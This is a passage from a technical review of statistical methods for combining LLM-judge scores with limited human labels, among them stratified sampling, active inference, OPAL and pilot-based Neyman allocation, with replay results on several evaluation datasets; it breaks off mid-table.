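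| Judge probabilities | Factor on HelpSteer2 | Factor on HelpSteer3 code |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Human-residual steering | 1.38 | 1.39 |

The unadjusted judge thus reduced the effective sample size on the code task by 40%. Very small inclusion probabilities can't explain this, because every item had the same chance of selection. Coverage stayed close to 95%, so the poor judge widened the intervals without making them misleading.

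The result is surprising because the estimate included a weight λ on the judge, which in PPI++ prevents such losses in large samples. The difference probably arises because the formula, like active inference, divides by the planned number of labels instead of the actual number, so setting λ to 0 doesn't give the plain human average. The variance depends on the average of (Y − λf)², so λ has to account for the overall level of the human scores as well as the differences between items.

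In an extreme case, humans accept half of the answers and the judge gives each one a probability of 0 or 1 at random. The best λ is one half, which makes the average of (Y − λf)² equal to 0.375. The variance of the human labels alone is 0.25, so the factor is 0.25/0.375, or 0.67. The loss comes from the extreme probabilities, since a judge that gave every answer 50% would be equally uninformative but have a factor of 1.

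After human-residual steering improved the judge's probabilities, a targeted sampling rule changed the effective sample size by only −1% on HelpSteer2 and +1% on the code task, compared with uniform sampling. The whole gain came from more accurate predictions. The 10% budget excludes the human ratings used to train and calibrate the judge.

### Robust sampling: moving toward uniform when errors are uncertain

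Gligorić and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was higher on texts it labeled correctly. Li and colleagues used confidence scores from the same project but made each text's chance of getting a human label proportional to 1 − C, where C is the stated confidence. Overconfident scores produced very small chances, which often made the intervals wide. The scores ranked texts informatively on average but were too extreme to use unadjusted. For a right-or-wrong label, 1 − C is an estimate of the squared error, so this rule omits the same square root that the original uncertainty score omits.

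Their robust sampling method chooses a point between such a rule and uniform sampling. It works as follows.

1. The team labels a first batch of items, the burn-in, and uses it to train a model that predicts the judge's squared error on each item. Call the prediction ê².
2. For each value of ρ between 0 and 1, it raises the original chances π to the power 1 − ρ and rescales them to fit the budget. Setting ρ to 0 keeps the original chances, and setting it to 1 gives uniform sampling.
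3. It calculates the variance that each ρ would produce if the predicted errors were too low in the worst possible way, up to a limit c.
4. It picks the ρ with the lowest worst-case variance and labels the remaining items with those chances.

At ρ = 1/2, the second step takes the square root of the original chances. For yes/no verdicts, this restores the square root missing from the uncertainty score. That may be why this path did better than a plain mixture with uniform sampling in Li and colleagues' comparison on the Pew election survey.

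The worst case in the third step has a simple form. If the total size of the mistakes in ê², measured as the square root of their summed squares, is at most c, the quantity to minimize is

Σ ê²/π + c·√(Σ 1/π²).

The second term penalizes small chances. In the running example, giving only 20 labels to passed answers makes it about 14 times as large as it is under uniform sampling. Without this term, the method can't correct an overconfident error model, because if the original chances are proportional to ê, they already minimize the first term and the method would leave them unchanged.

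Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, robust sampling has no higher variance than either the original rule or uniform sampling. The proof requires the method to find the best ρ as the data grow, which they show it can do with an accurate error model. A team with an overconfident judge and few labels may not have such a model. The worst-case term offers some protection, but they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to c, which they choose by cross-validation. The guarantee is also relative to uniform sampling with plain PPI, so if the judge is poor enough to make plain PPI less precise than human labels alone, robust sampling can be less precise too.

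In a toy example with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the error estimates were too low in one region and too high elsewhere. The table shows how many labels uniform sampling with the same predictions would need to match each method.

| Sampling rule | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 |
| Uncertainty-based | 1,213 |
| Robust | 1,491 |

Robust sampling turned a 13% loss into a 6.5% gain. On the Pew survey, Li and colleagues counted the burn-in labels toward the budget. The method stayed close to uniform sampling when the burn-in was small and moved toward the targeted rule as the burn-in grew. Across the survey, census data and three text collections labeled by GPT-4o, it was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes clearly better. As described, the experiments used the uncertainty-based rule without the half-and-half mixture that already prevents the most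 extreme weights, so they give little indication of how much robust sampling improves on that simpler fix.

### OPAL: fitting a smooth labeling rule

Ma and Candès replace the fixed mixture with a flexible curve in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. The curve gives the chance of a human label for each value of an uncertainty score u. For yes/no labels, u is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. The chance has the form

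π = exp(−[β₁h₁(u) + β₂h₂(u) + …]),

where the functions h are smooth building blocks called splines. A computer finds the coefficients β that give the lowest estimated variance while keeping the expected number of labels within the budget and every chance at or below 1. This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the overall minimum. Because the curve is smooth, items with similar scores get similar chances, and one erratic score has little effect.

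Smoothing doesn't help when a large group of items has the same false confidence. OPAL's basic version estimates the variance from p(1 − p), so it relies on the judge's probabilities being accurate. In the running example, u has only two values, and a flexible curve could give the items at each value whatever chance of being labeled minimizes the estimated variance. This would match Neyman allocation based on the judge's probabilities, with about 160 labels on passed answers if the judge is 99.3% sure and 20 if it is 99.996% sure. To detect the overconfidence, the team has to learn the judge's errors from human labels.

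In an experiment on headlines about global warming, Ma and Candès set aside 200 labeled headlines to learn how GPT-4o's error depends on its stated confidence. OPAL then did better than a half-and-half mixture, even when the mixture could update its predictions as labels arrived and OPAL could not.

OPAL's intervals are proven to be valid in large samples, even though the team fits the labeling curve to its own data. The proof doesn't guarantee that OPAL will beat uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are wrong.

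The largest reported gain is for chest X-rays from 19,596 patients. The target was the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between patients under 40 and older patients. OPAL's effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels. The baseline was human labels alone, so the gain includes the benefit of the predictions and can't be compared with Li and colleagues' 6.5%.

Inaccurate uncertainty scores reduced OPAL's effective sample size in a simulation with about 2,000 labels and one group making up only a fifth of the data. The effective sample size was 3,500 with the true uncertainties and 2,750 with estimates from a model trained on 200 items. With the estimated uncertainties, both uniform sampling with predictions and the uncertainty-based rule gave wider intervals than human labels alone.

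All the real-data experiments estimated odds ratios between two groups. OPAL can send more labels to the group that contributes most to the variance, while the other methods divided the budget by group size. That advantage disappears when the target is a single average. OPAL's lead was smaller on protein data, where the two groups were closer in size, which suggests that a good deal of its lead came from how it divided labels between the groups.

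### Prediction-powered active testing

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use a separate model to predict where the labels will matter most. They extend the active testing method of Kossen and colleagues by adding a correction based on cheap predictions. Their target is a model's average loss. Applied to judge scores, the estimate would be the average over the labeled items of

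V × [Y − λ(f − average of f over the pool)],

where V is the weight that Farquhar and colleagues derived for choosing items one after another, and λ works as in PPI++.

A surrogate model predicts the possible human labels for each remaining item. The method selects the next item with probability proportional to the square root of the expected square of the expression in brackets. It also mixes in a small share of uniform sampling, as in ordinary active testing.

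For a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The intervals are valid in large samples if no item's chance of selection becomes too small, whether λ is fixed or calculated from the labels. Neither property guarantees a lower variance than uniform sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues consider the case where the corrected and uncorrected quantities vary by similar amounts. They expect λ = 1 to help only when the correlation between those quantities is above one half, and λ = 1/2 only when it is above one quarter. λ = 1/2 is therefore safer with a weak judge.

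The experiments used 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions on four tabular datasets and two image collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Except at very small budgets, the method had a lower median squared error than both uniform sampling and ordinary active testing in almost every case. With λ = 1 on Tiny-ImageNet, it only matched uniform sampling.

Ordinary active testing did worse than uniform sampling on both image collections, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The new method was less sensitive to the same surrogate because its correction removes part of the variation before the weights multiply it, so an unexpected error adds less noise. In a separate comparison on four datasets, the full method also beat uniform sampling with a PPI correction, so the selection helped too.

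The main results are again median errors, which barely reflect the rare bad runs that a confident judge can cause. The experiments also didn't use an AI judge to score another model's answers, so they don't test whether a surrogate can find mistakes that the two models share.

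## Comparisons against a simple stratified sample, October 2026

Most papers on targeted labeling compare their method with uniform sampling. A simpler option for a team with judge scores is to group the answers by score, label the same share of every group, and take the stratified mean of the human labels. Liu and colleagues used this design as the baseline in a study released in October 2026, which tests the main alternatives on the same data and judge scores.

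### Replaying labels that already exist

The study uses four collections in which humans had already labeled every item:

- AlpacaFarm has 648 pairs of model answers. Each label is the share of votes, usually four, that favored one of the two answers.
- Chatbot Arena has 2,870 votes on pairs in which exactly one answer came from a GPT-4 model. One target is GPT-4's average preference score. Another is the difference between its averages against Claude and against GPT-3.5.
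- HelpSteer3 has 2,017 pairs of answers to coding, general, multilingual and science questions.
- AttributedQA has 19 systems that answered the same 1,000 questions and cited a passage for each answer. The target is the share of a system's answers that its cited passages support, according to the majority of five raters.

Two fairly small open models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, judged the preference pairs. AutoAIS, a model that estimates whether a passage supports an answer, judged the AttributedQA items. Four preference targets with two judges each, plus 19 AttributedQA systems, make 27 configurations.

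In each replay, a method has all the judge scores but gets human labels only for the items it selects. Liu and colleagues know the remaining labels, so they can measure how far each estimate is from the true average. The usual budget is a quarter of the pool, or 250 labels for each AttributedQA system.

The reference design ranks the answers by judge score, cuts the ranking into ten strata of equal size and labels a quarter of each. If a collection has natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four task types, each group gets its own ten strata. The results below are each method's mean-squared error (MSE) divided by the reference design's, so a ratio of 0.9 means a 10% lower MSE.

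### Grouping by score provides most of the gain

Without score strata, the MSE was higher in every configuration. The table shows the MSE ratios for the preference data. Both estimates are unbiased, so each ratio is also the factor by which the stratified design reduces the number of labels needed for the same MSE.

| Target | Mistral as judge | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 1.23 | 1.40 |
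| Chatbot Arena, average score | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Chatbot Arena, difference between opponents | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.42 | 1.62 |

On Arena and HelpSteer3, the unstratified sample still divides the labels among the natural groups, so this baseline differs slightly from uniform sampling over the whole pool.

The gains were larger on AttributedQA, where the ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.96 and exceeded 2 for 14 of the 19 systems. A team could get these gains by using the judge's confidence only to rank the answers, with no correction or pilot.

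To check that the judge's information was responsible for the result, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items and rebuilt the strata. The MSE was then, on average, within 0.2% of the unstratified sample's. Stratifying by uninformative scores therefore did essentially no harm at this budget, as Neyman's theory predicts.

The small gains on Arena probably reflect how hard it is to predict one user's vote. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a commercial model, agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of Arena comparisons. If the human and the judge each pick the first answer about half the time, this agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. With that correlation, the PPI++ formula gives a label-savings factor of only 1.16, the same as Qwen's in the table.

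### Little is left for a correction

Correcting the human average with judge scores worked well on the preference data, even without grouping items by score. The label-savings factors ranged from 1.06 to 1.62 for this correction with a fitted weight λ, as in PPI++, and from 1.07 to 1.62 for stratification alone. As with image classifiers, the two gains largely overlap.

Liu and colleagues measured the remaining gain by calculating the best fixed λ for each stratum from all the human labels, including those a real team would not have. Using these values lowered the reference design's MSE by only 1.00% to 3.48% on the preference data and 1.46% to 5.27% on AttributedQA.

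A real team has to estimate λ, and the estimation error can exceed the possible gain. Fitting a separate λ in each stratum, as StratPPI does, raised the MSE by 3% to 9% on the preference data. On AttributedQA, the effect ranged from almost no change to a 4% increase. When the budget was 5% of the pool instead of 25%, separate λs raised the MSE by 30% to 106% on the preference data and by 14% to 20% on AttributedQA.

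Sharing one λ across strata and penalizing large values made the correction safer. At the usual budget, its MSE was 0.1% to 0.5% higher than the reference's on the preference data, and between 2.5% lower and 0.4% higher on AttributedQA. Two methods that can fit curved relationships between judge scores and human labels didn't do much better, with MSEs between 0.6% lower and 3.3% higher than the reference's on the preference data.

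These results add the stratified baseline missing from the original StratPPI experiments. They suggest that much of StratPPI's advantage over PPI++ came from grouping the items rather than correcting within each group.

More strata are not always better, however. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, splitting each of the four task types into ten strata makes 40 strata, and 30 of them get only two labels. Five strata per task type gave a slightly lower MSE with Qwen's scores. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten strata, or fewer when the budget is small.

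### Moving labels to the uncertain groups

Liu and colleagues then kept the stratified human mean and changed only the allocation, using a version of StratPPI's confidence-based rule. For yes/no labels, the number of labels in a stratum is proportional to its size times

√(s(1 − s)),

where s is the stratum's average judge score.

On AttributedQA, this rule lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On HelpSteer3, it lowered the MSE by 3.0% with Mistral and 7.1% with Qwen. On AlpacaFarm and Arena, the change in MSE ranged from a 0.4% reduction to a 3.9% increase.

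The largest reduction was for RTR-2, a system that retrieves a passage by keyword search and then answers from it. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran et al., 2022) found that the cited passage supported only 26.0% of its answers. In each of the five strata with the lowest judge scores, all 100 human labels were the same, presumably rejections. Labels there add almost nothing to the judge's scores, so moving most of them elsewhere nearly halved the MSE. This is close to the running example, except that here the judge is reliable about bad answers instead of good ones.

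The largest increase was for Post + reranking. In this system, the language model PaLM writes an answer, a search engine finds 50 passages, and AutoAIS picks the passage it scores highest as support for the answer. AutoAIS therefore both chose the evidence and judged it. Picking the highest of many scores favors passages that AutoAIS overrates, so some of its mistakes have scores close to 1.

In this system's top stratum, the judge's scores were almost all near 1, but humans accepted only 77% of the answers. The allocation rule cut the stratum's labels from 25 to five, so each label represented 20 answers instead of four. This change accounts for about nine-tenths of the net increase in MSE, as calculated from the published figures.

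The other system that used AutoAIS to choose its evidence, RTR + reranking, had the second-largest increase, at 51.3%. Bohnet and colleagues had already found that AutoAIS's average scores correlated at 0.96 with the human averages across systems, but that humans scored the reranked systems lower than this pattern predicted. For individual answers, the correlation was much lower and varied more between systems. A judge can thus rank systems well and still be poor at identifying which answers need human labels.

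The table converts some of these results into label-savings factors relative to human labels without score strata. When a team labels a quarter of a pool, the finite-pool correction exaggerates the difference between two allocations. The last column removes this effect by assuming the labels are a tiny share of a much larger pool.

| Target | Proportional allocation | Allocation by judge confidence | Allocation by judge confidence, very large pool |
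|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-2 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Post-7 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| RTR-10 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| RTR + reranking | 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Post + reranking | 1.7 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chatbot Arena average, Qwen | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For the two reranked systems, allocating labels by confidence removed all or nearly all of the gain from grouping. The best preference result was about 1.7, and most of that also came from grouping.

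RTR-2's factor of 5.4 also overstates the number of labels saved in the actual pool. Uniform sampling would need about 640 of the 1,000 labels to match the precision of 250 targeted ones, or about 2.6 times as many. With 50 labels, the variance ratio fell to 3.9, partly because every stratum gets at least two labels. The five strata in which all human labels were the same therefore used at least 10 of the 50.

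### How much a better allocation could achieve

Liu and colleagues also used all the human labels to calculate the best possible allocation for each pool. Compared with proportional allocation, it would lower the MSE by 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Arena, and by 7.5% or 11.1% on HelpSteer3, depending on the judge. On AttributedQA, the reduction would range from 7.8% to 69.3%.

On AlpacaFarm and Arena, human votes varied by similar amounts at every judge score, so dividing labels proportionally among these strata was already close to optimal. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen, the confidence-based rule gained 7.1 of the 11.1 percentage points available.

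This fits the calculations in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, where unequal sampling saves the most when the judge's reliability differs sharply between groups. Reliability differs this way in RTR-2 but not in the Arena data.

### Making the judge less confident

If overconfidence causes bad allocations, reducing the judge's confidence should help. Liu and colleagues tested this with temperature scaling, keeping the strata, budget and estimator the same. A temperature of 0.5 turns a probability of 80% into about 94%, and a temperature of 2 turns it into about 67%.

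Sharpening the judge's probabilities raised the MSE in 26 of the 27 configurations, and softening them lowered it in 20. If the judge gives every answer in a stratum a probability of 99.9%, a temperature of 2 lowers this to about 97%. This raises the predicted standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.17, so the stratum gets far more labels.

Softening also moved the allocation closer to proportional in 25 configurations, so the improvement may have come from relying less on the judge's confidence rather than from making that confidence more accurate. In one preference configuration, the MSE fell even though the softened scores were further from the human averages. The same fixed temperature made the results worse in seven configurations, so it isn't a reliable fix.

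### Active inference against the same baseline

The choice of baseline had the greatest effect on the results for methods that set a separate chance of a human label for each item. Liu and colleagues tested two:

- Robust active inference, from Li and colleagues, uses a pilot to decide how far to move from uncertainty-based sampling toward uniform sampling.
- Capped active inference is a version of Zrnic and Candès's method from the GLIDE library. It goes through the items in random order and stops before exceeding the budget.

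The robust method had a lower MSE than its own uniform control for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The control used the same pilot and correction, so selecting items clearly helped. But the robust method had a lower MSE than the stratified human mean for only four systems, and capped active inference did for seven. These counts stayed the same after Liu and colleagues adjusted for the number of labels each method actually used.

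Using the judge's confidence to allocate labels among strata helped on all seven systems where capped active inference did well. On six of them, the stratified method had a lower MSE than capped active inference. When the judge's confidence was useful for choosing which items to label, a team could usually gain at least as much by using it to divide labels among strata.

On the preference data, robust active inference had an MSE 6% to 32% higher than the stratified mean. On AlpacaFarm and Arena, its MSE was within 1% of its uniform control's, so the choice of items can't explain the higher MSE. The method fixes λ at 1, as in plain PPI, which adds noise when the judge is weak. In all four Arena configurations, it did worse than unstratified human labels with no judge. Capped active inference, which fits λ, beat the stratified mean in one of the eight preference configurations, by about 1%.

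This is partly a test of complete procedures, and a robust sampler with a fitted λ might do better. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried selecting individual items within the strata, using the sequential weights of Farquhar and colleagues. On AttributedQA, with proportional allocation and no correction, the MSE was between 4.8% lower and 0.7% higher than with uniform sampling within strata. On the preference data, it was between 1.2% lower and 2.2% higher. Choosing items by the judge's confidence made little difference once they were grouped by score.

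### Whether the factor-of-two ceiling applied

Several AttributedQA factors are well above 2. For a judge that gives graded scores, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies only if the judge's soft agreement with humans is no higher than the evaluated model's score, so these factors alone don't contradict it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Bohnet and colleagues report soft agreement for each system, but the gain from stratification implies a minimum for it.

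Let b be the system's true score and F the label-savings factor for proportional stratification. The average variance of the human labels within the strata is b(1 − b)/F. This can't be smaller than the variance that remains once the exact judge score is known, so soft agreement is at least

1 − 2b(1 − b)/F.

For RTR-2, b is 0.26 and F is 2.74, which gives 86%. Because its score is below one half, that 86% should be compared with the 74% of its answers that humans rejected. Swapping "accept" and "reject" doesn't change the judge's agreement or the variance of the estimate, so the theorem also applies to the share of rejected answers.

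The same calculation for all 19 systems gives soft agreement between 71% and 86%. For each system, this is higher than both the share of accepted answers and the share of rejected ones. The gap is smallest for RTR + reranking, which has soft agreement of 72.4% and a system score of 71.4%. By this measure, AutoAIS was more accurate than every system it judged, and the ceiling did not apply to any of them. This is plausible because checking whether a passage supports an answer is usually easier than finding both the answer and the passage.

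The AttributedQA results therefore show that targeting can increase the savings from a good judge, but they don't test whether targeting can exceed a factor of 2 when the judge is weaker than the evaluated model. The preference data don't test this either. Their labels include ties and averages of several votes, which the yes/no theorem doesn't cover, and none of their factors reached 2.

### How far the results may carry over

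The strongest results come from AttributedQA, whose answers and judge date from 2022. Current systems may make fewer mistakes that are as easy to identify as RTR-2's. All 19 AttributedQA systems also answered the same questions, so they don't provide 19 independent tests. The preference judges were small models, and a stronger judge could separate the answers better, although GPT-5.2's agreement rate suggests that Arena votes would remain hard to predict. HelpSteer3 excludes items with high disagreement among annotators, so its labels may be easier to predict than those a team would collect.

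Labeling a quarter of the pool is also more than many teams can afford. With 5% labeled, the gain from confidence-based allocation on HelpSteer3 with Qwen fell from 7.1% to 2.6%. The gain from grouping held up better, with ratios on AttributedQA still between 1.48 and 2.96. Liu and colleagues found that low MSE did not guarantee correct rankings or reliable intervals.

The study is a preprint, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. In the closest earlier comparison, Fogliato and colleagues tested image classifiers and reached the same conclusions about corrections and confidence-based allocation.

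### Selecting a subset that matches the pool

*Metric Match* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) selects items for humans to label in order to estimate how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores, rather than to estimate the evaluated model's average score. A team might use this correlation to decide whether the judge is reliable enough to use.

The method needs scores from several other AI models as well as the judge. It works as follows.

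1. The team calculates the correlation between the judge and each of the other models over the whole pool, then averages these correlations.
2. It draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the human-label budget.
3. It calculates the same average correlation within each subset and keeps the subset where it is closest to the value for the whole pool.
4. Humans label that subset, and the team calculates the correlation between the judge and the humans.

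Metric Match assumes that a subset that represents how AI models agree with one another also represents how the judge agrees with humans. The method resembles Gini and Galvani's choice of Italian districts that matched the national averages, except that it starts with random subsets. Unell and colleagues accept some possible bias in return for a smaller typical error.

The tests used 15 sets of human ratings from four collections, including stories, news summaries and medical texts. Each of five models was used as the judge, with between five and 50 human labels. On average, the method's error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. For one measure of agreement on medical texts, 25 labels chosen by the method were as accurate as 50 chosen at random. If an expert takes five minutes per label and charges $500 an hour, this would save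 about $1,042.

Metric Match's advantage in any single evaluation is modest. It had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons across settings and budgets, but had a lower error in only 53.8% of individual trials. With 50 labels, that share was between 46.5% and 52.8%, depending on the measure of agreement. A team would notice the benefit mainly with very small budgets.

Metric Match also did better than what the paper calls stratified sampling, but that baseline differs from the one in the replay study. The paper's version takes an equal number of items at each judge score and doesn't reweight them by how common each score is. This changes the mix of items and can distort the correlation even with many labels, so the result doesn't show that matching subsets beats a properly weighted stratified sample.

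For an average score, the equivalent method would keep the random subset whose mean judge score is closest to the pool's. Proportional stratification already makes the sample's judge scores closely match the pool's, and it gives every item a known chance of selection. Choosing among random subsets would probably improve little on stratification, though neither study tested this.

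## Using a pilot sample to learn where the judge errs, 2024 to 2026

Allocating labels by the judge's confidence can backfire, as it did on the two reranked AttributedQA systems, where humans rejected many answers that the judge scored close to 1. To check for this problem, a team can label a small first batch, called a pilot, and use the results to decide where the remaining labels go.

The basic two-stage design works as follows.

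1. The team groups the answers by judge score.
2. Humans label a few randomly chosen answers from every stratum.
3. The team calculates the standard deviation of the pilot labels in each stratum.
4. It puts these standard deviations into Neyman's formula and divides the remaining labels accordingly.
5. It combines the labels from both stages into one estimate.

Step 3 suits a stratified mean of the human labels. If the team also uses the judge's scores to correct the estimate, as in StratPPI, it needs the standard deviation of the residuals instead. The residuals are the differences between the human labels and the values predicted from the scores. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, February 2026) analyzes such corrected estimates. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of that paper, the residual variation within each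 stratum determines the efficient allocation.

### Why small pilots mislead

In the version of the running example where humans would reject 5% of the passed answers, the best division of 400 labels gives 254 to passed answers and 146 to flagged ones. A team that doesn't know this might start with ten labels in each group. The chance that all ten passed answers are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are, the estimated standard deviation for passed answers is zero, and Neyman's formula assigns all 380 remaining labels to flagged answers.

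In those runs, the team reports a final estimate of about 90% with a margin of 1.0 point, although the true score is 86%. In the other 40% of runs, the pilot contains at least one rejected answer among ten labels. The formula then gives passed answers about 280 labels or slightly more, and the margin is close to the best possible 2.7 points.

The table shows how often a pilot contains no errors at all from a stratum.

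| Pilot labels in the stratum | 1% error rate | 2% error rate | 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 60 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 1% |

Using more strata makes this worse. A pilot of 50 labels spread over ten strata provides only five labels for each.

### Theory from randomized experiments

Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that divide participants between a treatment group and a control group. The two groups correspond to two strata of equal size, so Neyman's formula assigns more participants to the group whose outcomes vary more.

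Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, consider a pilot whose size stays fixed while the main experiment grows without limit. They show that Neyman allocation based on such a pilot can give estimates with higher variance than an even split would. This happens when outcomes vary by similar amounts in both groups, because an even split is then already close to ideal and noise in the pilot moves the allocation away from it. It also happens when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. They advise against Neyman allocation when the pilot is small and researchers expect either condition.

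Kurtosis is high in strata where the judge is nearly always right. For yes/no labels with an acceptance rate r, it equals 1/(r(1 − r)) − 3. This is 1 when humans accept half of the answers and 18 when they accept 95%, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. With ten labels, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 15% of the true variance when the acceptance rate is 50%, and about 130% when it is 95%. The variance estimate is therefore least reliable for the large group of passed answers, where having too few labels is most harmful.

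Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, asks how much a small pilot should change the allocation. Of the 10,905 experiments that researchers first registered with the American Economic Association between 2016 and 2025, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported using it to set the chance of assignment to each group. Yamin proves that putting pilot estimates directly into Neyman's formula has an unlimited worst-case loss, however large the pilot. If all the pilot outcomes in one group happen to be the same, the formula assigns nobody else to that group. A minimum share for each group limits the loss, but no single minimum works well, because a high one stops the design from adapting even when the pilot is informative and a low one offers little protection.

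Yamin instead calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation, then chooses the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss over those intervals. With two groups, this amounts to using the midpoint of each interval in Neyman's formula. When the pilot is very small, both intervals include every possible value, so the midpoints are equal and the split stays even. As the pilot grows, the intervals shrink and the allocation approaches Neyman's.

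The same formula works for the running example if the team multiplies each interval by the group's share of the pool. With ten pilot labels per group, the rule keeps the proportional division, so a pilot that finds no judge errors does no harm. But with Yamin's general-purpose intervals, the rule can't change the division until a group has about 37 pilot labels. Even with 100 pilot labels in each group, half of the budget, it would typically lower the passed answers' share of later labels only from 80% to 74%, while the ideal share is 63%. Yamin's tighter intervals for yes/no outcomes would let the rule change the division sooner.

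Simulations based on four published field experiments show the same tradeoff. In a design stratified by gender, representative sampling with an even split between treatment and control had a variance 5.59% above the ideal. The direct method, which puts the pilot's estimates straight into Neyman's formula, raised the variance to 72% above the ideal on average with a pilot of 30 people. With a pilot of 500, it achieved 31% of the possible gain over the even split, and Yamin's rule achieved 47%. Yamin also tested four modified versions of the direct method, including one with a minimum share for each group, and all four still lost substantial precision with a pilot of 30.

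### Burn-in for active methods

Methods that choose individual items also need labels to learn where the judge errs. Sequential active inference retrains its model as labels arrive, while robust sampling starts by labeling a burn-in sample.

On the Pew election survey, Li and colleagues also tried setting each person's chance of selection in proportion to the predicted error, without the robust adjustment. After a short burn-in, this gave a much higher variance than uniform sampling. The variance fell below that of uniform sampling only as the burn-in grew and the error model improved.

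A burn-in can also waste information. In the version of robust active inference that Liu and colleagues tested, each pilot label corrects the judge's score only for its own item, and the later labels have to represent everything outside the pilot. Let N be the number of items in the pool, L the total number of labels and P the number in the pilot. With uniform sampling in both stages, this raises the variance by a factor of about

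(1 − P/N)/(1 − P/L)

compared with a single uniform sample of L labels and the same correction. For AttributedQA, with 32 pilot labels in a budget of 250, the factor is 1.11. For AlpacaFarm, with 32 in a budget of 162, it is 1.18.

This may partly explain why the method did poorly against the stratified human mean on AttributedQA. Its MSE was higher on 15 systems, but by at most 11% on 12 of them. Using the pilot labels more fully might have reversed some of these results.

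### Combining the pilot with the later labels

Liu and colleagues compare three ways to combine the pilot and later labels in the two-stage stratified design. In a stratum of N answers, the m pilot labels average A and the q later labels average B.

- Completion counts each pilot label once and uses the later labels to estimate the average of all the answers outside the pilot. The result is C = (m·A + (N − m)·B)/N.
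- Composite mixes the pilot average with the completion estimate. The result is g·A + (1 − g)·C, where g is a weight that the team fixes before the pilot.
- Pooling takes the plain average of all the labels in the stratum, (m·A + q·B)/(m + q).

In each case, the team then combines the strata as in the stratified human mean.

Completion is unbiased even if the pilot labels determine q. Once the pilot is over, the later labels are a random sample of the remaining answers, so their average is right in expectation whatever their number. Composite is unbiased too, because the pilot average and the completion estimate are both unbiased and g doesn't depend on the labels. Liu and colleagues, who took the idea of a fixed weight from Yamin, set

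g = m(N − n)/(n(N − m)),

where n is the number of labels the stratum would get under proportional allocation. If the team then sticks to n labels, composite equals their plain average.

Pooling is unbiased only if the team fixes both m and q in advance. If q depends on the pilot labels, those labels affect their own weight in the average.

A stratum of four answers shows the difference. Humans would accept three of them, so the true average is 0.75. The team labels two at random, then labels one more if the two labels agree, or the remaining two if they differ. Proportional allocation would have used three labels, so g is 1/3.

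| Pilot labels | Later labels | Chance | Completion | Composite | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted | One accepted | 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two accepted | One rejected | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One accepted, one rejected | Two accepted | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Pooling's estimates are too high on average because each pilot label has a weight of 1/3 when the pilot contains no rejection but only 1/4 when it contains one. Pooling still has the lowest MSE here (0.017, compared with 0.021 for composite and 0.031 for completion) because its bias is small and its estimates vary less.

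The bias can be much larger. In the running example with ten pilot labels in each group, the pooled estimate averages about 88.3%, but the true score is 86%.

Completion loses precision even when the pilot does not affect the later quotas. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the labels for the pilot and kept the overall division of labels proportional. Completion had an MSE about 19% higher than the one-stage stratified mean, because the remaining 80% of the labels had to represent 95% of the pool. Composite and pooling matched the one-stage result exactly.

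### Learned quotas against quotas from judge scores

The AttributedQA replays used a pilot of 50 labels per system, five from each of ten strata. Liu and colleagues then divided the remaining 200 labels in several ways. For the learned quotas, they used the pilot to estimate the standard deviation of the residuals in each stratum. They put the square root of that estimate into Neyman's formula, instead of the estimate itself, so that noisy estimates had less effect. They set the score-based quotas using only the judge's confidence.

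How much learned quotas helped depended heavily on how the estimate combined the two batches. Compared with the one-stage proportional design, learned quotas lowered the MSE on none of the 19 systems with completion, on one with composite and on 14 with pooling. Score-based quotas with pooling lowered it on 17. With pooling, learned quotas had a higher MSE than score-based quotas on all 19 systems, by a median of 9.6%, and introduced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points.

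The table shows MSE divided by the MSE of the one-stage proportional design, so lower is better. The last column is for quotas halfway between the learned and score-based ones, and each ratio in it is the product of two published ratios.

| Target | Score-based, pooling | Learned, composite | Learned, pooling | Half and half, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-2 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Post-7 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
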